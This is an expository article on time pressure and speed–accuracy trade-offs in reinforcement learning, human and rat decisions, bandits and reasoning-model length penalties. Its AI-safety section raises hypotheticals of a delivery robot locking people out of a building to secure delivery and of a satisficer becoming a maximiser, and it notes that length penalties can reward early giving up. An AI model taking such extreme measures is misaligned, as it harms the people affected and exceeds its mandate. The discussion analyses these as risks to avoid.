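With this change, the gridworld agent always went for the 50 points, although no training episode lasted longer than three steps. The Hopper improved as well. After training in episodes of only 200 steps, it could hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time.

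If a designer wants a robot to hop indefinitely but gives it a countdown to an artificial cutoff, the robot will probably learn the dive. Leaving the clock out can also lead to unwanted behaviour. Without a clock or discounting, the Hopper sometimes learned to stay in one place and collect the small bonus for not falling over.

Neither remedy would change what the robot does in Gao's grid at a step cost of 2. Its episodes aren't cut short, its value estimates are exact, and the nearest exit gives it the highest expected return. Only a different step cost would help. Nor would either remedy stop the car from overtaking with one step left before a real deadline, since knowing the time is what makes it overtake. A designer whose agent rushes can therefore first correct how training handles the cutoff, then retrain the agent. If it still rushes, the score is the more likely cause.

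### The agent's own mistakes

An agent's mistakes during training can also affect how much risk it takes to save time. The standard illustration is cliff walking, from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. The agent must cross a grid of four rows and twelve columns from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and the ten squares between those corners are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, but stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest route, along the edge, takes 13 moves, and a route along the top row takes 17.

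Sutton and Barto compare two learning rules for an agent that makes a random move one time in ten to discover better routes. Q-learning estimates the value of each action as if the agent will act perfectly from then on, and it learns to walk along the edge of the cliff. Sarsa takes the agent's future random moves into account, and it learns a safer route further from the edge.

A quarter of the random moves go down, so each step along the edge carries a 2.5% risk of falling, and ten steps carry a 22% risk of at least one fall. The edge route saves at most four points per crossing but loses 100 or more on about one crossing in five. The Q-learning agent therefore scores worse during training, even though its route is the best one for an agent that never moves at random. If the experimenters gradually reduce the random moves to zero, both methods end up taking the edge route.

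The penalty for each step makes the edge attractive, but how much risk the agent accepts for those four points depends on whether its learning rule accounts for the agent's own errors. A robot that will keep slipping after training needs the kind of estimate Sarsa makes.

### One agent for several time limits

In all these examples, the agent learns one policy for one way of scoring time. But the value of time often changes from day to day. In *Time Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Reinke (2020) gives the example of going out for lunch, where we want the best restaurant in the neighbourhood on a quiet day, but the best one we can reach within a fixed time on a busy day. An ordinary learner would have to learn from scratch whenever the scoring changed.

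Reinke's agent learns many policies at once and chooses one at the start of each episode. One version, the Independent γ-Ensemble, contains 45 copies of a Q-learner, each with a different discount factor. The copies with low factors learn to take nearby rewards, and those with high factors learn to go further for larger ones. They can all learn from the same experience, because Q-learning can improve its estimates for one policy while the agent follows another. Each copy also estimates how much reward its policy collects and how many steps it needs. When the agent gets a new objective, it puts each copy's two estimates into the formula for that objective and picks the copy with the best result.

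Reinke tested this in a grid world with seven exits, where the more distant exits gave larger rewards. The agents faced nine objectives in turn, for 6,000 episodes each. The objectives included collecting as much reward as possible, finding the shortest way to an exit with a reward of at least 6.5, collecting as much as possible within five steps, and maximising the average reward per step. After its first round of learning, the ensemble adapted to each new objective immediately, while ordinary Q-learning needed about 3,000 episodes every time.

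However, the ensemble never learned the way to one of the exits with any of its discount factors, even though this exit was the best under the five-step limit and no other exit gave as much reward in so few steps. The medium method in the earlier question-answering example was missed in the same way, as it was the best choice only under certain deadlines. Reinke's second version, the n-Step Ensemble, avoids this problem and found the missing exit. Each of its 20 modules learns to collect as much reward as possible in a given number of steps.

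Both versions choose a policy by its average number of steps, which is risky under a strict limit. A route that is equally likely to take four or six steps averages five, so it appears to meet a five-step limit but exceeds it half the time. Reinke acknowledges that the method is only an approximation for some objectives.

A single policy can also cover a range of speeds if it receives the time as an input. In *Time-Aware Policy Learning for Adaptive and Punctual Robot Control*, Jia and Chen (2025) describe a robot policy that receives two extra signals, the remaining time and a time ratio, and adjusts its behaviour continuously. The time-aware Hopper also received the time as an input, but here the aim is to let people set the pace after training.

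### A speed reward that made agents more reliable

In *Temporal Self-Imitation Learning*, Jia and Chen (2026) rewarded simulated robots for finishing sooner, and the robots also succeeded more often, so speed pressure doesn't always reduce quality. The tests covered 15 robot manipulation tasks, such as assembly and tool use, and 15 navigation puzzles.

Their method keeps a record of the fastest success so far for each starting configuration. A new success earns the ordinary success reward plus a bonus:

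success reward × (1 + the smaller of 1 and target time ÷ time taken).

This is a gated speed reward, since a failure earns neither part. A robot that matches the record gets twice the basic reward, and one that takes twice as long gets one and a half times the basic reward. Ignoring other rewards, a method that matches the record and succeeds more than 75% of the time therefore earns more on average than a perfectly reliable one that takes twice as long. The target works like the reference time in the gated multiplier described earlier, except that it comes from the robot's own performance, so a hard configuration is not judged by the target for an easy one. The algorithm also stores the fastest successes and trains the policy to imitate them.

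On the manipulation tasks, the full method reached a success rate of 95.1%. A version that imitated the same fast successes without giving extra weight to the faster ones reached 89.3% and was slower. A simple per-step penalty, which added up to a tenth of the success reward over a full-length episode, improved some measures but was much less effective overall.

The likely reason is that the original score rewarded delay. The manipulation tasks paid small shaping rewards for partial progress, and a robot could collect many of them by hovering near a half-finished job, much as the bicycle earned points by circling. Rewarding fast success corrects this flaw in the score. The puzzles had no such rewards. There, the main problem was that the agent found a solution and then forgot it, so the stored examples helped in a different way. The speed bonus probably did not account for the whole gain,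 but a version with the adaptive target and no imitation also improved both success and speed under normal training conditions.

None of the main measures in these tests captured wear, rough handling or near misses. Jia and Chen say that some applications may need slower, safer or smoother behaviour, which would require further terms in the score.

### Worlds that do not wait

Unlike a grid world, the physical world keeps changing while a robot computes. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an analysis by Riemer and colleagues (2024) that attributes an agent's losses in such a world to three causes: it doesn't act often enough, it acts on out-of-date observations, and it has not yet found the best policy. The paper notes that the first two are specific to the real-time setting.

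Learning can itself cause delay. *Synchronous vs Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning in a Real World Robot* (2025) compares robot arms that stop to update their policy with arms that keep acting while separate processes update it. The arms that kept acting performed better, mainly because less time passed between actions. This gave finer control and more data from each run.

For language models, the delay comes largely from reasoning. The main experiments in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* tested models in three games that kept running while the models reasoned: crossing a busy road, steering a snake towards food, and cooking with a partner. The researchers did not train the models on the games. They compared a reactive agent, which answered within each game update, with a planning agent, which could reason across several updates.

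The reactive agent's average score fell from 0.89 on easy versions of the games to 0.15 on hard ones. The planning agent scored 0.92 when the game updated every 32,000 tokens, but 0.05 when it updated every 4,000, often producing a good plan for a situation that no longer existed. A combined system, AgileThinker, ran a planner and a quick responder side by side and gave the responder access to the planner's unfinished reasoning. Its score fell only to 0.50 on the hard games and to 0.58 at the fastest pace. A reasoning model that was cut off when time ran out scored 0.01, against 0.39 for the reactive agent, because it usually hadn't yet produced a useful action.

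Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, went further and trained a model under such conditions. They used Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and versions of the games Frogger and Snake that advanced after a set number of tokens, whether or not the model had chosen an action. The reward had no term for speed. In the basic version of Frogger, reaching the far side of the road earned 1 and being hit by a car earned 0, however long the crossing took. The model had to act quickly only because the cars kept moving while it generated tokens.

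Schneider and colleagues made three changes to ordinary training. The model practised in a game that kept running instead of a paused one. It received new observations while still reasoning, so it could revise an outdated plan. The game started slowly, updating once every 1,600 tokens, and sped up every 40 training steps. In runs that ended at 50 tokens per update, each speed-up shortened the interval by about a fifth.

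The table shows how often three differently trained versions won a Frogger task in which the frog had to cross the road and come back. None of them had practised this task.

| Tokens per update | 400 | 200 | 100 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training in a paused game | 49.2% | 8.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Training with reasoning cut off at each update | 97.2% | 27.8% | 27.3% | 24.2% |
| Training with all three changes | 94.6% | 91.8% | 88.3% | 69.3% |

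The first version, from the paused game, never made a reasoning error in these tests, but cars hit it while it was still computing its move. The second always acted in time and lost only through bad moves. Schneider and colleagues had forced it to act at every update, so it could not spend two or three updates on a difficult decision even when it was in a safe place. The third version could take that extra time, and at the fastest pace it lost 19.0% of its games by acting too late and 11.7% through bad moves.

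A separate test in Snake suggests that time pressure can also interfere with learning. With 50 tokens per update, a model trained at full speed from the beginning earned 0.60 of the available reward on the kinds of task it had practised, while one that started slowly and built up to the same speed earned 0.85. The first model seems to have settled on poor habits before it had learned to play well. The reward and the final pace were identical, so the better policy was available to both models, and neither a change in the optimum nor a misunderstood cutoff explains the gap. On the Snake task the models had not practised, however, the slow start made much less difference at that pace (0.60 against 0.57).

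These results come from one small model in simple two-dimensional games, with time measured in tokens. The gradual start also requires slowing the world down, which is easy in a simulator but impossible on a real road.

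## Satisficing and the speed–accuracy trade-off

A fast, imperfect answer can be the right choice when each extra second lowers an agent's reward, because the agent may lose more by searching for the best answer than it gains by finding it. How much imperfection is justified depends on how quickly answers improve with time. In simple cases we can calculate this exactly, and experimenters have tested whether people and rats come close to the optimum.

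### Good enough

Economists traditionally assumed that people know their options, can rank every outcome and work out which option is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon saw no evidence that anyone performs these calculations in situations of any complexity. He proposed simpler procedures that a mind with limited information and computing power could carry out.

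One simplification replaces the full scale of outcomes with two grades, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might regard $15,000 or more (in 1955 prices) as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. Psychologists call this boundary an aspiration level. The search ends at the first option that is sure to reach it.

An offer of $25,000 is better than one of $16,000, even if both are satisfactory, but Simon argued that the seller may never have both in front of him. If offers come one at a time, he has to accept or refuse each before he sees the next, so he needs a price at which to say yes.

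In chess, stopping a search early may lose nothing. Eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences, but Simon had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each of two middle-game positions. He looked for a move that led to a clearly won position, then checked the opponent's replies to it. A player who finds such a move has no reason to look for another, because all wins count equally.

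Simon named this procedure satisficing in a 1956 companion paper. In it, he imagined an animal that needs only food and wanders over ground where food is scattered at random. If food isn't too rare, the animal can survive by heading for the first food it sees, without comparing every possible route.

A seller who accepts an offer without finding out whether the buyer has the money isn't satisficing but taking a shortcut.

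### Where to set the bar

How high should the aspiration level be? Suppose that each option's quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, that looking at an option costs c, and that there is no limit on the number of looks. The agent has an option of quality b. The next one is better with probability 1 − b, and when it is better, it is better by (1 − b) ÷ 2 on average. The expected gain from one more look is therefore

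(1 − b)² ÷ 2.

Looking again is worthwhile as long as this exceeds c. The two are equal at

b = 1 − √(2c),

so the agent should accept the first option above that bar. Each look succeeds with probability 1 − b, which means that the search takes 1 ÷ √(2c) looks on average. At a cost of 0.02 per look, the bar is 0.8 and the search takes 5 looks. At 0.08, the bar is 0.6 and the search takes 2.5 looks. Four times the cost halves the search.

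The next table shows what other bars would earn at a cost of 0.02.

| Bar | Average looks | Average quality accepted | Quality minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| none, take the first | 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.58 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | −1.01 |

An agent that insists on 0.99 gets a nearly perfect option and ends up far worse off than one that takes whatever comes first.

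The calculation requires the agent to know c and the spread of the options. Simon noted that his own procedure needs no explicit estimate of the cost of further information. A rough bar may work because any bar from 0.7 to 0.9 in the table scores within 0.05 of the best. The house seller can also adjust his price, raising it after three good offers in a week and lowering it after two months without one.

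A designer's mistake about c is harder for the agent to correct. If the right deduction is 0.02 per look but the score deducts 0.08, the agent lowers its threshold to 0.6 and stops after an average of 2.5 looks. The options it accepts average 0.8 in quality instead of 0.9. After subtracting the right 0.02 per look, it ends up with 0.75 instead of 0.80. The loss is small because the penalty is only four times too high. With a penalty of 0.5 per look, the agent takes the first option it sees.

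### Weighing the evidence

Sometimes an agent has only two options, doesn't know which is right, and can gather more evidence by waiting. For *Regulation of the decision threshold by the locus coeruleus*, researchers trained 32 rats to watch lights flash on their left and right and to poke their nose into the port on the side more likely to flash. The rats could answer whenever they liked. They typically took about a second and were right 76% of the time, and most were more accurate when they waited longer.

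Psychologists often describe such decisions with the drift-diffusion model. A running total of evidence, x, starts at zero, rises with evidence for one answer and falls with evidence for the other. On average it moves towards the right answer at a steady speed, called the drift, but noise keeps pushing it in both directions. When x reaches an upper threshold θ or a lower threshold −θ, the agent gives the corresponding answer. Raising the threshold makes the agent slower but more accurate. The model is the continuous version of a statistical test that, as Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948, reaches any given accuracy with the fewest observations on average.

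The threshold that gives the highest reward rate, the number of right answers per unit of time, depends on D. Here D is the time in each trial not spent deciding, such as the pause before the next question, and no longer a deadline. *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (Nguyen, Josić and Kilpatrick, 2018) gives the general solution, which takes four steps when drift and noise both equal 1.

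1. When the total stands at x, the odds in favour of the answer it points to are e^(2x) to 1. An agent that stops at θ is therefore right with probability p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2θ)).
2. The total ends at θ when the agent is right and at −θ when it is wrong, which averages θ(2p − 1) in the direction of the right answer. Since it moves in that direction by 1 per unit of time on average, this is also the average decision time.
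3. Dividing the length of a trial by the chance of a right answer gives the time per right answer, (θ(2p − 1) + D) ÷ p. Substituting for p turns this into θ(1 − e^(−2θ)) + D(1 + e^(−2θ)).
4. At the minimum, the slope is zero, so 1 − e^(−2θ) + 2θe^(−2θ) − 2De^(−2θ) = 0. Multiplying by e^(2θ) gives exp(2θ) − 1 = 2(D − θ).

The equation has no simple solution for θ, but a computer can solve it quickly. The table compares the best threshold with two other strategies, answering with 99% accuracy and guessing immediately.

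| D | Best accuracy | Average decision time at that accuracy | Time per right answer, best threshold | Time per right answer, 99% accuracy | Time per right answer, guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.15 | 1.67 | 3.28 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.87 | 6.53 | 7.32 | 10.00 |
| 20 | 97% | 1.72 | 22.30 | 22.48 | 40.00 |

When D is 1, the best strategy is wrong nearly one time in three. The careful agent takes almost twice as long per right answer as the best strategy, which is slower than even the guessing agent. A longer wait before the next question favours accuracy, as in the earlier reward-rate example.

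This is close to the strongest case for a fast, imperfect answer, and it assumes that the only penalty for a wrong answer is the missed reward. If each wrong answer also loses a point, the optimal accuracy rises from 69% to 85% at D = 1, and from 90% to 96% at D = 5. A delivery robot should be even more careful if falling down the stairs would break it.

The best decision time also depends on how clear the evidence is. If the evidence is pure noise, the agent should guess immediately, since waiting won't help. If it is very clear, the agent is right almost immediately anyway. Deliberation is most useful in between. For an error rate e, the best decision time as a share of D is

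1 ÷ [1 ÷ (e × ln((1 − e) ÷ e)) + 1 ÷ (1 − 2e)].

This share peaks at about 19%, when the agent is wrong 17 or 18% of the time. Researchers find the formula convenient because it contains neither the drift nor the threshold, so they can tell whether someone is too slow just by measuring how often they err and how long they take.

### Do people find the best threshold?

People new to such tasks tend to be too careful. Balci, Simen and colleagues (2010), in *Acquisition of decision making criteria*, tested whether practice would correct this. Seventeen adults judged whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right. They earned two cents for each correct answer and lost nothing for errors. Depending on the block, 0%, 4%, 8%, 16% or 32% of the dots moved together, while the rest jumped at random. Each block lasted five minutes, so answering slowly meant giving fewer answers. The participants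 completed 13 to 15 daily sessions of about an hour.

After about five sessions, the participants' decision times were close to optimal on the three easier levels. Their accuracy had stayed roughly constant as they got faster, so the extra time they took at first had gained them almost nothing. On the two hardest levels, they remained too slow. When no dots move together, every answer has a 50% chance of being right, and participants can earn more only by answering sooner, but many still kept looking at the dots at least some of the time.

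Balci and colleagues found support for two explanations of the excess care. At first, the participants seem to have valued being right beyond the two cents it earned them, and this preference largely faded with practice. The slowness that remained may have been a sensible response to uncertainty. People don't know exactly how long the pauses last, so they can't set the best threshold precisely, and a threshold that is too low reduces the reward rate more than one that is too high by the same amount. In the example above with D = 5, a threshold that is too low by half a unit loses 6% of the reward rate, while one that is too high by half a unit loses 3%.

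The participants also seem to have used a single threshold for all three easier levels instead of one for each. That lost them very little money and saved them from working out how hard each block was. Simon would probably have called this satisficing.

People found it harder to do well when the stakes varied between trials. Khodadadi, Fakhari and Busemeyer (2018), in *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes*, showed people a canoe that moved left and right in small random steps, more often in one direction than the other, and asked which way it would eventually go. The canoe's position was the running total of evidence, so the experimenters could read each person's threshold from where the canoe was when they answered. Easy trials were mixed with hard ones that paid less, and a cue before each trial showed which kind it was. In one-minute blocks, the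 best strategy was to spend little time on the hard trials and save it for the easy ones. Several participants never learned to do this.

When the experimenters left out the cue, the best strategy was to use a single threshold that fell as the trial went on, waiting for good evidence at first but accepting weaker evidence if it didn't come. Participants instead seem to have tried to estimate how hard the trial was and set a threshold to match.

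Other evidence is more favourable. Drugowitsch, DeAngelis and colleagues (2015), in *Tuning the speed-accuracy trade-off to maximize reward rate in multisensory decision-making*, reanalysed decisions that drew on more than one sense and found near-optimal reward rates. Taylor, Brown and Evans (2025), in *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate*, found that people do at least as well with a fixed number of trials as with a fixed amount of time. However, *Of monkeys and men*, a study of impatience in such decisions, points out that much of the evidence comes from models whose threshold stays constant within a trial. It is less clear how close people come to the best threshold that can vary within a trial.

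### Slow at first, better later

So far, the agent's skill has been fixed. But a beginner's choice of speed also affects how good it becomes. *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* (Masís, Chapman and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of this in rats. A rat licked a central port to start a trial, looked at an object on a screen, and licked left or right to indicate which of two objects it was. The rat received water if it was right and a timeout if it was wrong.

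After training, about 15 of the 26 rats earned more than 99% of the highest reward rate possible for their eyesight and skill, as estimated with a drift-diffusion model. Early in training, they responded much too slowly to maximize their reward rate, and one typical rat gave up more than 20% of the rate it could have had. A beginner can hardly tell the objects apart, so it would get more water in the short term by guessing quickly.

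The trouble with guessing is that the rat hardly looks at the objects, so it learns little about them. Masís and colleagues built a simulated network that learns from its errors, and derived from it a version of the drift-diffusion model in which the clarity of the evidence improves with practice. When a beginner's answers are right about half the time,

learning speed is proportional to decision time ÷ (decision time + D),

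reward rate ≈ 0.5 ÷ (decision time + D).

For a beginner, taking longer over each decision speeds up learning but lowers the rate of right answers. With one unit of time between decisions (D = 1), an agent that guesses immediately gets 0.5 right answers per unit of time and learns nothing. A beginner that takes one unit over each decision gets 0.25, but learns at half the maximum speed.

In simulations, a greedy learner that always chose the threshold with the best immediate reward rate spent a long time making many errors. Learners that responded more slowly at first soon overtook it and collected more reward in total. They didn't need to plan precisely. A learner that began with a moderately high threshold and gradually lowered it towards the best immediate one earned 99% as much reward as a learner that knew in advance how long the task would last and how good it could become.

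To test the cause, Masís and colleagues gave 12 trained rats a new pair of objects. They made seven answer more slowly than their own previous average and five more quickly. Both groups learned, but the slow group improved faster. This could simply mean that a longer look helps on the trial in question, so the researchers used the model to estimate how much information the rats extracted per unit of time. That rate also grew faster in the slow group. The slow rats earned less at first but overtook the fast ones about halfway through, and their total reward tended to be higher by the end.

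In another experiment, 16 rats saw new objects they could learn, and eight saw transparent or nearly transparent ones, which gave them nothing to learn. The first group slowed down for many sessions. The second slowed down briefly, then became faster than it had been with the familiar objects, though it was still wrong half the time. The slowness of beginners therefore can't just be a reaction to novelty or to making errors. It seems much more likely that rats slow down because it helps them learn, and stop doing so when they have no prospect of improving.

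The estimates of skill depend on the drift-diffusion model being roughly right, and the results all come from one kind of visual task. Still, they raise a problem for anyone who scores a learner on speed from the first day. Suppose, in the example with D = 1, that a beginner takes one unit of time over each decision for the first 1,000 units, and can then read the evidence as well as the agent in the earlier table. By then it has 250 fewer right answers than guessing would have given it. From then on, it gets about 0.6 right answers per unit of time instead of 0.5, so it needs another 2,500 units to catch up, and if the job ends before that, guessing throughout would have scored higher.

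Discounting can make the slow start not worthwhile even if the job never ends. In this example, the slow start is worthwhile only when γ is above about 0.9997 per unit of time. At γ = 0.99, the learner should keep guessing forever.

An ordinary policy gradient learner doesn't make this comparison, because its updates don't reward attempts for making it more skilful later. In this respect it resembles the greedy learner in the simulations. A heavy penalty on slowness early in training could remove the careful attempts the learner would have improved from, and lightening the penalty later may not bring them back. The rat experiments don't show that this happens in reinforcement learning, but the Snake model that did worse after practising at full speed from the start may be an example. If so, the remedy is to introduce the speed pressure gradually.

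### Too many options to try

Learning also takes time when an agent has to try many options to find a good one. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. In a popular method called Thompson sampling, the agent starts each round by drawing one possible state of the world at random, in proportion to how likely it currently thinks that state is. It then takes the action that would be best in that state. The agent therefore tries actions that might be excellent, and drops them as it learns that they aren't.

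This works badly when there are very many options. In *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, Russo and Van Roy (2018) consider a case where rewards lie anywhere between 0 and 1, as in the stopping problem, and the agent sees an option's exact reward after one try. If there are K options, no method has more than a t in K chance of having tried the best one after t rounds. With infinitely many options, Thompson sampling never repeats one, because even after it finds a reward of 0.999, the untried options almost certainly include a better one.

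*Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Tse and Van Roy, 2017) introduced a version of Thompson sampling in which the agent aims for an action within a tolerance ε of the best. As in ordinary Thompson sampling, the agent draws a possible world and finds the best action in it. If any action it has already taken would come within ε of that one, it takes the earliest such action instead of trying something new.

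To measure the benefit, they add up each round's shortfall from the best possible reward, discounting later shortfalls by a factor of γ per round. Thompson sampling loses half a point per round on average, for a discounted total of 1 ÷ (2(1 − γ)). The satisficing agent loses up to about 1 ÷ (2ε) while it searches. After that, it loses ε ÷ 2 per round on average, which adds at most ε ÷ (2(1 − γ)). The sum of these two bounds is smallest at ε = √(1 − γ), where it equals 1 ÷ √(1 − γ).

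| γ | Tolerance ε | Loss of Thompson sampling | Loss of the satisficing version, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 5,000 | 100 |

The advantage grows without bound as the agent becomes more patient. The calculation is almost the same as the one for the stopping rule. An unsuccessful try loses about half a point, spread over the 1 ÷ (1 − γ) rounds in which the agent will use what it finds, so the loss per look is c = (1 − γ) ÷ 2. Substituting this into the bar of 1 − √(2c) gives 1 − √(1 − γ), the same tolerance.

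In this problem, a poorly chosen tolerance increases the satisficing agent's losses, but it is still better than having no tolerance. With γ = 0.9999 and a tolerance of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the agent loses about 505 points, which is five times more than it should lose but only a tenth of what Thompson sampling loses.

Real problems have a finite number of options and often noisy rewards. Russo and colleagues simulated four problems with 250 options each, three of them with noise, and in all four the satisficing version of Thompson sampling improved faster in the early rounds. Standard Thompson sampling keeps looking for the best option, so given enough time it should overtake the satisficing version, which may stay slightly below the best, so an agent with 250 options and a million rounds has little reason to satisfice.

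### The best program for a limited machine

All these calculations ignore the time they take, so an agent could spend longer working out when to stop than it saves by stopping then. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian avoided this problem by looking for the best program instead of the best decision. For a given machine, class of environments and score, the bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest expected score in those environments, out of all the programs the machine can run.

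In symbols, if L is the set of programs that the machine M can run and V(l, M, E) is the expected score of program l in the environments E, the bounded-optimal program is

l* = the l in L with the highest V(l, M, E).

The environment changes while the program thinks, so the score already reflects the time spent thinking. By this standard, a chess program that always finds the best move but usually runs out of time is bad. One that plays decent moves within the limit may be optimal for its machine, even if it makes mistakes that a faster machine would avoid. The program doesn't need to calculate when to stop thinking, because a programmer, evolution or training may have built in a good stopping rule.

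Finding such a program exactly is usually too hard, so Russell and Subramanian also studied an easier target, a program that would do as well as the best one if its machine were faster by some constant factor. For example, suppose a program gives better answers the longer it runs, but its running time must be set in advance and the deadline is unknown. The agent can run it for one second, then restart it for two, four, eight and so on, always keeping the last completed answer. If the deadline comes just before the eight-second run ends, nearly 15 seconds have passed and the agent has the answer from the four-second run. In general, a machine four times as fast would make up for not knowing the deadline.

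Masís and colleagues point out that most work on bounded optimality takes an agent's limits as given. Their rats improved their own limits, giving up water for several days to see the objects better afterwards. A program that is best for an agent's current skill may therefore be poor for learning.

The definition also takes the score as given, so it justifies a quick answer from the designer's point of view only if the time penalty reflects a real drawback of waiting.

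### Agents content with enough

In AI safety, "satisficer" often has another meaning. The worry is that an agent that maximises a slightly wrong goal may take extreme measures to get the last bit of it. One proposal is therefore to build an agent that only aims to get its expected utility, its own measure of how well things will go, past a threshold. Unlike Simon's satisficer, which stops early to save effort, this agent may think for any length of time about how to reach its goal.

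Suppose the delivery robot accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of delivering the mail on time. It could walk down the corridor at a reasonable hour, or it could lock everyone else out of the building, which would raise the chance to 99.9%. Both plans pass the threshold, so the robot doesn't need the extreme one, but the definition of satisficing gives it no reason to prefer the ordinary one. Stuart Armstrong made a stronger version of this objection on the forum LessWrong in 2011, arguing that an easy way to pass a threshold may be to become a maximiser, or to build one.

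One reply is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor described in a 2016 paper. It starts from a base distribution of actions that we have some reason to think are mostly harmless, such as those a person might take in the same job. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top portion, say 20%. No action can then become more than five times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If one action in 10,000 there is disastrous, the quantilizer takes a disastrous one at most once in 2,000 choices on average, whereas a maximiser would take one every time if disastrous actions scored best.

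The two meanings of satisficing overlap here. When each look takes 0.02 off the score, the searcher with a bar of 0.8 takes the first option above it. Since options turn up at random, it is equally likely to take any of the top 20%, exactly as a 20% quantilizer would be. An agent that satisfices to save time therefore gets the same protection, provided that its options turn up at random from a mostly harmless source. If its search goes straight to the most extreme plans, the bar gives no protection.

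The quantilizer's guarantee is also only as good as the base distribution, and it weakens as the agent makes more choices. If each choice has a 1 in 2,000 chance of disaster, an agent that makes 1,000 independent choices has about a 39% chance of causing at least one. Choosing from the top 50% would be safer, but the actions would be closer to what the person would have done.

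## Length penalties in the training of reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called the chain of thought, before it answers. A reward based only on correct answers does not encourage it to stop early. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a report by the Chinese company Moonshot AI on one of its models, describes the usual result, in which responses grew much longer during reinforcement learning and accuracy rose with them. The same happened with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Moonshot AI still added a length penalty, which lowers the training reward as the response gets longer.

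### Why developers penalise length

Each token takes computation, both in training and in use. It also takes time, which people notice most when they ask something simple. Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, call waiting time the essential measure for real products, although most researchers count tokens instead.

Some of the text also seems to be unnecessary. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, found that a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers wrote an average of 5,560 tokens per problem on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style questions, although ordinary language models can solve many of these in under 1,000. Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, found that models often keep checking after reaching the right answer, and that about one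 response in ten got stuck repeating itself.

A needless check and a check that catches a mistake can use the same number of tokens, and a length penalty lowers the reward for both.

Developers usually apply these penalties within the group method described earlier, in which the model writes several rollouts for the same problem and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The penalty therefore has an effect only when those rollouts differ in length. Training never directly compares a long proof with a short sum, since they belong to different groups.

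### Four formulas

The simplest penalty is a hard token budget. During training, ThinkPrune cuts off each response after L tokens and scores it 1 if the remaining text contains a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, a correct answer after 400 tokens scores the same as one after 3,999, so the limit directly affects only responses that would exceed it. The model still gains by aiming well below the limit, because response lengths vary between attempts.

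Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, instead put a target length in the prompt ("Think for 2,000 tokens", for instance) and train the model to hit it. The reward is

correct − α × |target length − actual length|,

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and α is 0.0003. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3 points. The pressure works in both directions, so a model that finds the answer early still gains by writing until it reaches the target. If it misses by more than 3,333 tokens, even a correct answer scores below a wrong one of the right length.

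Aggarwal and Welleck also trained L1-Max, a version that treats the number as an upper limit. Its gated speed reward gives a wrong answer nothing and a correct answer 0.5 at the limit, more if it is shorter and less if it is longer.

The formula in *Kimi k1.5* has no fixed target and compares each rollout with the shortest and longest in its group:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest).

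A correct rollout receives λ. A wrong rollout receives λ if λ is negative and 0 otherwise, so it can lose points for being long but can't gain any for being short. Training multiplies this length term by a weight and adds it to the reward for correctness.

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, use a fully gated form,

correct × (1 − α × σ(z)).

z is the number of standard deviations by which the response is longer than the average correct response to the same problem. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) converts z to a number between 0 and 1. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) explains that comparing responses to the same problem avoids penalising long reasoning too heavily on problems that require it. A wrong answer scores 0 at any length.

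The four formulas score the same four rollouts differently, as the table shows. The token budget is 500, the target in the prompt is 600, and the Kimi weight and Arora and Zanette's α are both 0.2.

| Rollout | Token budget | Target length | Kimi | Arora and Zanette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 200 tokens | 1 | 0.88 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| Correct, 600 tokens | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | 0 | −0.12 | 0 | 0 |
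| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0 | −0.12 | −0.10 | 0 |

### Short failures and long ones

In the Kimi column, each rollout's length term before weighting depends on where its length falls between the shortest rollout, at 200 tokens, and the longest, at 1,000. The correct rollout with 200 tokens gets λ = 0.5, and the correct one with 600 tokens gets 0 because it is halfway along the range. The short wrong rollout would also get 0.5, but the formula reduces this to 0 because the answer is wrong. The long wrong rollout gets −0.5.

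A short failure therefore scores higher than a long one. This makes little difference when the group contains correct answers, which score about 1 point more than either. But suppose the problem is so hard that all four rollouts fail, with lengths of 200, 400, 800 and 1,000 tokens. Without a length penalty, they would all score 0, and the model would learn nothing from them. With the penalty, they score 0, 0, −0.05 and −0.10. The two shortest failures are now above the group's average, so training makes them more likely.

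Suppose a serious attempt is the longest rollout in its group and succeeds with probability p. It scores 0.9 if it succeeds and −0.1 if it fails, for an average of p − 0.1. A quick failure scores 0, so giving up is better when p is below 10%, or in general below half the weight on the length penalty. Under Arora and Zanette's formula, trying is better whenever there is some chance of success and α is below 1, because a long failure also scores 0.

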